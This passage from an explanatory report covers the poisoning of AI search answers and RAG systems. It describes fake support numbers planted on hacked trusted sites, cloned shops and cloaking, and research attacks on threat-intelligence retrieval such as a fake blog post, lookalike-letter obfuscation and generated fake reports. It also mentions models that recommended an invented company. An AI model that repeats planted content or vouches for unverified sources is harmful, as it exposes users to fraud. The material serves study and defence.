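*Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes a very similar scheme from the victims' side. Couch-Friedman, a consumer advocate who handles travellers' complaints, found that fraudsters were hacking the sites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies and adding documents with false airline and hotel phone numbers, unnoticed by the sites' administrators. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode then presented the numbers as official.

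Marcia Hannon needed to change a Swiss International Air Lines booking for six people in their 70s and 80s. The number on the tickets was disconnected and 47 people were waiting for the airline's chat, so Hannon searched Google and called the number it displayed. The supposed agent sent a card authorisation form with the Swiss logo, and a company with no connection to the airline charged $4,500. American Express had already flagged and blocked the charge. It is unclear from the account whether Hannon took the number from an AI answer or an ordinary result.

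Similar reports go back to 2025. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* describes a Las Vegas property developer named Rivlin who asked Google's AI for the number of a cruise line's shuttle service, gave card details to a well-informed representative and found fraudulent charges the next morning. Aurascape, an AI security company, traced false phone numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google to text that scammers had planted online, Gizmodo reported. Tech Edition (2025) describes a 65-year-old who lost more than $3,000 after searching Google for the call centre of Swiggy, an Indian food delivery company. Swiggy has no customer phone line and warns people about fake ones, yet Google's AI Mode listed numbers for it.

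There is little official confirmation. An entry in the AI incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), mentions financial losses and unauthorised charges. But an AI system wrote that summary, and the OECD does not present it as its own view. The National CIO Review's *AI Search Summaries Are Being Manipulated by Scammers* mentions warnings that banks and credit unions sent their customers. These warnings are somewhat better evidence, since a bank has little to gain from false alarms.

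### Cloned shops

TechSpot's *PSA* reports that in June 2026 Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, found links to copies of two British retailers' websites in ChatGPT's shopping results. One site copied the home furnishings retailer Dunelm, and others copied the shoe and bag brand Russell & Bromley. A shopper asking for popular bags could get a list of styles and prices with links, some of them to the copies. These sites offered discounts of up to 80%, took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details.

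Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January 2026. The retailer Next absorbed it, and the brand no longer had its own website. People kept searching for one, and the copies took its place.

Louise Baxter, who heads the scams team at National Trading Standards, a British consumer protection body, called the appearance of scam sites in AI results worrying. Her comment is official recognition of the problem but includes no count of victims. Dunelm told customers to use only its own website or app and said it acts against fraudulent sites.

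### Malware through search results

SEO poisoning can also lead searchers to malware. Fake antivirus programs were an early example. Google examined 240 million pages over 13 months and counted over 11,000 domains that spread such programs, Niels Provos of Google reported in 2010. They made up about 15% of the malware domains that Google detected during those months.

Later groups chose their queries more carefully. Gootloader, an operation that the security company Sophos analysed in 2021, used about 400 hacked servers at a time. It made a Canadian medical practice's website rank first on Google for a very specific kind of property contract. Searchers who clicked saw what looked like a forum discussion of their exact question, with a download that led to ransomware or a program that steals banking details. In 2024, Sophos found the same operation ranking first for a question about whether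 Australians need a licence to own a Bengal cat. By then it was selling other criminals access to infected computers.

Other groups imitate popular software. In May 2026, Microsoft described fake download sites for computer utilities. It had counted more than 150 of their domains since March. Visitors got the genuine tool along with malware, so they had little reason to suspect anything.

The largest documented harm comes from China. In January 2026, the country's computer emergency response centre and the security firm ThreatBook reported that a group called Black Cat had compromised about 277,800 computers in two weeks of December 2025. The group had pushed fake installers for Chrome and the text editor Notepad++ to the top of Microsoft Bing's search results. It is unclear whether all of the computers' owners found the installers through Bing.

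Some criminals buy advertisements instead of manipulating the search ranking. The FBI warned in December 2022 that criminals were placing ads above the ordinary results, using web addresses similar to those of real businesses. In 2025, the security firm ReliaQuest reported that sponsored links had taken employees looking for their company's payroll site to a fake login page, and that thieves then redirected their wages. A more robust ranker would not have prevented this, because the system that sells and checks advertisements had accepted the ads.

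### Did offenders need optimised text?

Some of the schemes used text written to rank well in search engines, but none of these reports describes anyone using a model's gradients to choose the words. The offenders published plausible pages that named a brand and met a need, on sites that search engines already treated as reliable.

| | Laboratory attacks | Live schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the index | Researchers insert the documents | Offenders hack trusted sites, post on them or imitate brands |
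| Text | Anything from word fragments to fluent passages | Readable pages with a false number, shop or download |
| Scale | Often one to 50 documents | Up to thousands of posts a day |
| What the reader sees | The indexed document, or an answer based on it | Sometimes a different page from the one indexed |
| Aim | A higher rank or a false answer | A call, a payment or an infected computer |

Two harmless demonstrations misled AI tools using only ordinary prose. Early in 2026, a BBC journalist wrote a blog post falsely claiming to be a champion hot dog eater, and ChatGPT repeated the claim to other users, according to Futurism. In Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, several AI tools relied more on a plausible but false investigation on Medium than on an invented brand's official FAQ page. Ahrefs sells search marketing software, so it benefits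 when companies worry about their online presence.

The laboratory method closest to these schemes is the black-box version of *PoisonedRAG*, which needs no access to the retriever. HotFlip produces gibberish, which would not suit a fraudster who also has to convince a caller. Investigators find these schemes by looking for false phone numbers and shops, so they could miss subtler manipulation of the ranking, and the absence of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

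Manipulating AI answers is easier when the articles can be hosted on trusted platforms. *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps a live network of articles written for AI answers, explains how this differs from older search spam. A spammer who wants a page to rank usually has to run or hack websites and build links to them. An article meant for an AI answer only has to be among the pages the system retrieves, so its producer can publish it on an existing platform that AI search engines already trust.

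Hacked hosts also weaken an argument for defences that count sources. Xiang and colleagues considered it unlikely that one attacker would control all the top-ranked sites for a question, but an operator who can post on dozens of university and government sites does not need to own any of them. Lasker says that readers, too, find a number more convincing when several sources confirm it. Filters that look for groups of similar passages might do better against such posts, but none of the tests described earlier used them.

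Sites used by Gootloader show search engines one page and selected visitors another, a practice Google calls cloaking. A defence applied to the indexed text, such as measuring perplexity or masking words, would miss the harmful page.

Many attackers also picked questions that few or no legitimate pages answered. Swiggy has no phone line, Russell & Bromley had no website, some brands have no regional shops, and few people write about licences for Bengal cats. Laboratory tests usually include at least one correct document alongside the hostile one, but when no correct document exists, even a mediocre fake can rank first. If the requested number or shop does not exist, the search should report that, but a retriever that always returns its closest matches cannot.

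### Retrieval, source selection or answer writing

A false number in an AI answer could come from any of three stages. The retriever may fetch a hostile page, the system may select it over better sources, or the language model may present a doubtful claim as fact. Outsiders usually see only the finished answer and its citations.

The marketing agency Fractl gave nine models simulated search results with one invented company among five real competitors, according to ConsumerAffairs. Six models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs, and two did so less often or with caveats. Only Claude Fable 5 consistently explained that it could not verify the company and left it out. This controlled test excluded retrieval, so the failure lay in how the models judged and used the results. The invented company appeared in every set of results, but live retrieval would presumably return one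 far less often.

The Ahrefs test separates the retrieval and judgment stages less cleanly. ChatGPT cited the official page in most answers, which suggests that it both found the page and preferred it. Copilot blended the official and false accounts, so it had found the false pages and failed to weigh them properly. Claude kept replying that the brand did not exist, which was correct, but it had not seen any of the pages, so its answers are little evidence of how well it would judge them.

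Podqi's figures show failures at more than one stage. When ChatGPT warned about a risky site, the site had still got into its answer, but the model had detected the danger. When a chatbot recommended a risky site, the later stages had failed too. The chatbots also made up regional shops, a different kind of failure that cleaner search results alone might not prevent.

In the fake support number cases, the answers matched planted pages, so retrieval probably fetched those pages. It is less clear whether the model also had better sources available. Swiggy's own warning was public, so either the system missed it or the model gave it too little weight. In the ordinary search cases, such as Gootloader, no model wrote an answer, and the ranking put the page first.

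The cause of ChatGPT's links to cloned shops is harder to identify. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone may have "poisoned" the underlying model by planting misleading content in the data it relies on. A live search could have produced the same links without any change to the model. OpenAI could check which documents ChatGPT had received, but a shopper with only a screenshot cannot. Even citations may not reveal the cause. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) refers to earlier findings that AI search engines sometimes answer from the model's internal knowledge without searching the web.

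*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) scores the credibility of the cited pages separately from how faithfully the answer reports them, which would narrow down the source of an error. If an AI Overview correctly copies a false number for an airline from a hacked university page, the answer is faithful, so the fault lies in retrieving or trusting that page. But a credibility score based on the university's reputation would miss the problem, and the auditor would still have to check the number with the airline.

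## Searching what criminals wrote: tools for investigators

Investigators who pursue such schemes may have to search a seized phone, a copy of a dark-web forum (a site that people reach with software that hides their identity) or thousands of reports by security companies. They may need every message about a delivery, including those whose writers deliberately avoided naming the goods, whereas a web searcher usually needs only one good page. Their search also has to find false documents, which a web search engine should keep away from its readers, because a suspect's lie can be evidence.

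### Finding every relevant document

The standard measure of completeness is recall:

recall = relevant documents found / all relevant documents

Suppose a seized phone holds 200,000 messages, 50 of which concern a drug delivery, and an investigator has time to read 500. Two search tools might perform like this:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant messages in the first ten | 10 | 7 (places 2 to 8) |
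| nDCG@10 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Relevant messages in the first 500 | 20 | 45 |
| Recall | 40% | 90% |
| Precision (share of the 500 that is relevant) | 4% | 9% |

A web searcher would prefer tool A, but it is much worse for the investigator because it misses 30 messages, one of which might identify the buyer or clear the suspect.

In a real case, nobody knows there are 50 relevant messages. The investigator could check a random sample of the unread ones, but would learn little from it because relevant messages are so rare. If tool A has missed 30 of the remaining 199,500, a random sample of 1,000 will contain none of them about 86% of the time.

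### Dutch police research

The Dutch project AI4Intelligence aims to help investigators find evidence in large collections of text, images and other data from online platforms, digital marketplaces and communication services. According to the University of Amsterdam's *AI4Intelligence project granted*, this work is slow by hand, and the law had no clear rules for AI tools at the time of the grant. The project therefore develops the tools, studies how investigators use them and works on legal rules, aiming to produce evidence that is admissible in court. Marcel Worring of the University of Amsterdam leads the project. The Dutch research council NWO funds it with the National Police, the Netherlands Forensic Institute, the research organisation TNO and seven companies.

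AI4Intelligence also appears among the projects of the Police AI Lab, which the Dutch police run with universities in Utrecht, Amsterdam and Delft. ICAI's *Police AI Lab* lists information retrieval as one of the lab's five main technical areas, but most of the lab's listed publications are about explanation and formal argumentation, which sets out reasons for and against a conclusion. That emphasis suits a police force that may have to justify its conclusions to a judge.

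One of the lab's researchers is studying how active learning can improve recall. Utrecht University's *Data-driven police work* describes the aim as to "quickly find all relevant information for a search query" in police texts. In active learning, the model selects the documents whose labels would improve it most, a person labels them, and the model is retrained. This reduces expensive labelling, but it may not help with a code word that the model confidently misreads, because a confident misreading would not prompt a request for a label.

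In other Dutch research, Daniel de Pascale, interviewed in JADS's *From the shadows to the frontlines of cybersecurity*, has worked on tools that help police monitor crime on the dark web. None of these project descriptions includes a recall figure.

### Retrieval from threat reports

Cyber threat intelligence is information about who attacks computer systems and how. Much of it consists of reports by security companies. Analysts link these reports to public catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK, which gives each known attack technique a number.

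*CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a test of RAG for this work, with 1,860 expert-checked questions drawn from four catalogues and the reports of 35 sources. Vocabulary is a problem even in these reports, whose writers want to be understood. A report may describe an intruder who "harvested credentials from memory", while the catalogue entry is called "LSASS Memory". Different companies also call the same Russian group APT29, Cozy Bear or Nobelium, so a query's vector can be closer to a report about another group than to one about the right group under a different name.

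Cheng and colleagues used ten language models to compare ordinary RAG with retrieval methods they designed for each kind of task. The largest gains from their methods were 35.2% for linking entries in different catalogues, 16.0% for matching a report to a catalogue, and 11.3% for combining several reports. Adding a re-ranker, or letting the model alternate between searching and reasoning, closed at most 5% of the gap between ordinary RAG and their methods, so a better general-purpose search system would not be enough.

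*Advancing Autonomous Incident Response* (2025) tested RAG on 100 real security alerts from a company. Across three open models, the answers averaged close to 5 for relevance and above 4 for groundedness (how well the retrieved documents supported them). The retrieved documents scored lower, probably because the sources had nothing useful on some alerts. These scores came from an automatic evaluation and do not measure how many relevant reports the search missed.

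Even when the search finds the right report, the model can misread it. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) deliberately excludes adversarial attacks and still finds models inconsistent and badly calibrated on real reports. A report on one group often mentions others that have used the same methods, and the model mixes the groups up. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes the same confusion when RAG fetches vulnerabilities or remedies that merely appear together in a text. It also warns that old advice may contradict newer reports.

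### Slang, code words and disguised letters

Criminals have reasons to make their messages harder to find. Suppose a group calls stolen bank cards "tickets". In a search for "stolen bank cards", BM25 would miss the message "two fresh tickets on Friday", and a dense retriever would probably place it near messages about concerts.

*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* warns that models trained on text from few languages or regions perform poorly on threats from others. A group that switches between languages within a sentence, and borrows slang from each, would presumably be even harder for these models to handle.

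To test something close to code words, Jin and Shin (2026), in *ARBITRA*, had a language model rewrite the important sentences in 31 threat reports, describing the same behaviour without the usual technical terms or tool names. When systems listed the ATT&CK techniques in each report, the rewriting lowered recall from 0.561 to 0.511 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and from 0.635 to 0.545 for Jin and Shin's own system. These modest losses are a poor guide to how a model would handle a private code word, which need not describe what the attackers did as the rewritten sentences still do.

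Disguised letters can do much more damage. *VICTIM* (Santagati, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Padua, tested five tools that extract ATT&CK techniques from threat reports. Santagati read 50 reports closely to list the correct techniques, then replaced letters with similar ones from other alphabets. The Cyrillic "а", for example, looks the same as the Latin "a" but has a different character code. The heavy version replaced about half of the letters. Another attack put an invisible character inside every word. The table shows recall.

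| Tool | Original reports | A few letters replaced | About half replaced | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackKG | 0.238 | 0.127 | 0.085 | 0.245 |
| LADDER | 0.154 | 0.118 | 0.006 | 0.139 |
| rcATT | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| TRAM | 0.370 | 0.272 | 0.064 | 0.370 |
| TTPHunter | 0.294 | 0.147 | 0.002 | 0.275 |

The tools missed most techniques even in the original reports, which Santagati attributes partly to the very thorough manual list. Under the heavy attack, four of the five tools found almost nothing. AttackKG's precision still rose from 0.197 to 0.366 because it named fewer techniques and made fewer mistakes, so precision alone would make the attack look like an improvement.

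Some of the replacements, such as "ц" for "u", are easy to see, so a reader would notice the heavy attack. That would not matter to a forum user who only wants to keep a message out of a keyword search. Santagati proposed cleaning the text and training on altered examples, but tested neither. Changing lookalike letters back should undo much of the damage, but in a forum where people write in both Russian and English, the program would have to leave real Russian words alone, for example by correcting only words that mix the two alphabets.

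VICTIM tested extraction rather than search, but the same trick would defeat exact word matching. It would probably also hurt a dense retriever, just as typing errors do.

### Invented and altered reports

Attackers can also write with investigators in mind. Jin and Shin recount that in 2018, the makers of the Olympic Destroyer malware built it to resemble the work of another hacking group, the Lazarus Group. In January 2021, Google found that state-backed hackers had set up fake accounts and blogs to target security researchers.

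*Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) tested whether experts could recognise a machine-written report. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports, then gave it the first sentence of a genuine text to continue. One result described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Russian and based in Moscow.

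Ten security professionals with an average of 15 years' experience each judged 28 genuine and 28 generated texts. They accepted 220 of the 280 generated texts as true, and 206 of the 280 genuine ones. They were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. (The paper also gives 36.8%, which does not match its own counts.) The professionals were not allowed to look anything up, so the study measures how convincing the texts were, not how often analysts would act on them. A quick search would have exposed the claim about APT41. But the fakes that the experts did catch contained more language errors, and current models make far fewer of those than GPT-2.

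Ranade and colleagues also fed a fake text about the SolarWinds hack into a program that builds a database of attacks. An analyst who asked which campaigns had relied on someone clicking an icon would then get SolarWinds as the answer. They demonstrated this with one example, and the database used exact queries rather than neural search.

Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta (2025), in *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework*, later attacked a RAG system that advises on attacks against internet-connected devices. One program identifies the attack, the search step fetches a description of it, and ChatGPT-5 Thinking recommends what to do. The researchers swapped words in the descriptions for near-synonyms until a BERT model mistook one attack for another. With the altered descriptions, ChatGPT's advice became less specific and less practical for small devices.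 But the altered texts had replaced the originals, so the experiment did not test whether they would outrank the originals in a search. The result applies to someone who can already edit the knowledge base.

*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that needs less access. In its scenario, an attacker plans to use a new web address for malware and first publishes a blog post calling it harmless. The post claims to report a technical investigation and recommends suppressing alerts. When an analyst asked about the address, the RAG system relied on the post and called the address benign. One document was enough because no honest source had written about the address yet. Scammers who target the public exploit similar gaps in coverage.

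Jin and Shin instead inserted plausible but unsupported claims about techniques into genuine reports. GPT-5.5's precision fell from 0.335 to 0.266, and that of their own system, ARBITRA, fell from 0.722 to 0.662. In ARBITRA, three specially trained models propose techniques from the report. The system accepts a technique at once if all three propose it. Otherwise the models generate arguments for and against it, and another model scores the arguments.

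ARBITRA's advantage depends partly on familiar material, since its training had covered every technique in that test. In a second collection, where more than half of the threat groups were new to it, its recall was 0.477, compared with 0.743 for GPT-5.5. New groups are often the ones an investigator most needs to find. Jin and Shin accept lower recall because a false entry in a threat database misleads everyone who uses it later. For a detective looking for evidence, missing a message may well be the more serious error.

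### Records of sources and searches

One safeguard is to consider where a document comes from as well as what it says. The AuthRank method of Jia and colleagues gives each document a credibility score based on PageRank. A language model compares pairs of documents and adds a link from a newer one to an older one if it seems to continue the same discussion. With n documents, the score of document d is then

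0.15 / n + 0.85 × (sum of the linking documents' scores, each multiplied by the share of its links that goes to d)

A document with no incoming links keeps only the small first term. The method also lowers the scores of old documents and adds credit for authors with a good record. To answer a question, the system retrieves twice as many documents as it needs, then keeps the half with the highest credibility.

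In the blog post test, the fake post had the highest similarity to the question (0.84) but a credibility of only 0.05. A genuine document with a similarity of 0.68 and a credibility of 0.21 moved ahead of it, and the system returned "don't know" on whether the address was dangerous. In five other cases, each with ten hostile passages, the system answered four correctly and abstained in the one where the search had found only hostile passages. On poisoned MS MARCO questions, AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases.

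The threat-intelligence test used only about 300 excerpts, and Jia and colleagues call it illustrative. They assumed the attacker did not know about the scores. An attacker who knew about them could publish several posts that support one another. A genuine first report by an unknown author would also score low, and they did not measure how often this happens.

Credibility scores suit an analyst who has to decide which report to believe, but they could do harm in a search for evidence, where a single message from an unknown account may be crucial. For such a search, a source record should establish where each document came from and preserve the original text. It should also include the query, the version of the search model and how many results someone read, since a new version may rank the same files differently and the defence may want to repeat the search.

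Exact quotations make an answer easier to check, but they don't prove it is right. One of ARBITRA's three models must quote a phrase from the report for every technique it accepts. When Jin and Shin mixed in passages from unrelated reports, that model's precision fell from 0.605 to 0.502, probably because it quoted real sentences about the wrong incident. Investigators therefore need a record of the document each quotation originally came from.

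### Human review

*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) concludes that analysts still have to check and expand what language models write. In one example, a model mistook the identifier of a software change for the fingerprint of a malicious file. Both are strings of letters and digits, so a reviewer would have to look the string up in an outside database to notice the error.

Unaided reviewers seem to be poor at recognising machine-generated threat intelligence. Besides the experiment by Ranade and colleagues, Jia and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people could not recognise it, whatever their background. *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, by Janku, Xiao and Caris, proposes using a language model to help check whether a report is authentic.

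Reviewers may also trust a tool simply because it agrees with them. According to the title of a 2023 paper on ICAI's list of the lab's publications, frontline public employees "trust AI recommendations if they confirm their professional judgment". An investigator who already suspects someone might therefore be less critical of results that support the suspicion. Review also cannot make up for low recall, because reviewers never see the messages that the search missed.

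### Keyword search alongside neural search

Running both kinds of search is sensible because they miss different documents. If neural search finds 30 of 50 relevant messages, keyword search finds 25, and 15 are in both sets, the investigator has 40 of the 50, a recall of 80%. However, the investigator also has a longer list of results to read.

Keyword search is especially useful once someone has worked out a code word. If "tickets" means stolen cards, a search for it will return every message that contains the word, including those about real concerts. A dense retriever might rank the concert messages first and leave those about stolen cards far down the list. Keyword search also makes it easy to explain to a court why a message appeared. However, it won't find a code word that nobody has recognised yet, and it misses words containing a Cyrillic letter unless the system corrects the spelling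 first.

The support for this safeguard is indirect. BM25 beat some neural retrievers in the tests by Li and colleagues, but on collections unrelated to crime. Cheng and colleagues tested retrieval on security companies' reports, written by people who were not hiding anything. Jia and colleagues did include hostile documents, but only among a few hundred excerpts from reports and articles. None of these studies tested neural search on seized files or criminal forums, so an investigator cannot learn from them how much it would miss there. Police could measure this on a closed case in which officers had already read all the files, by running both searches and counting how much of the known evidence each one missed.
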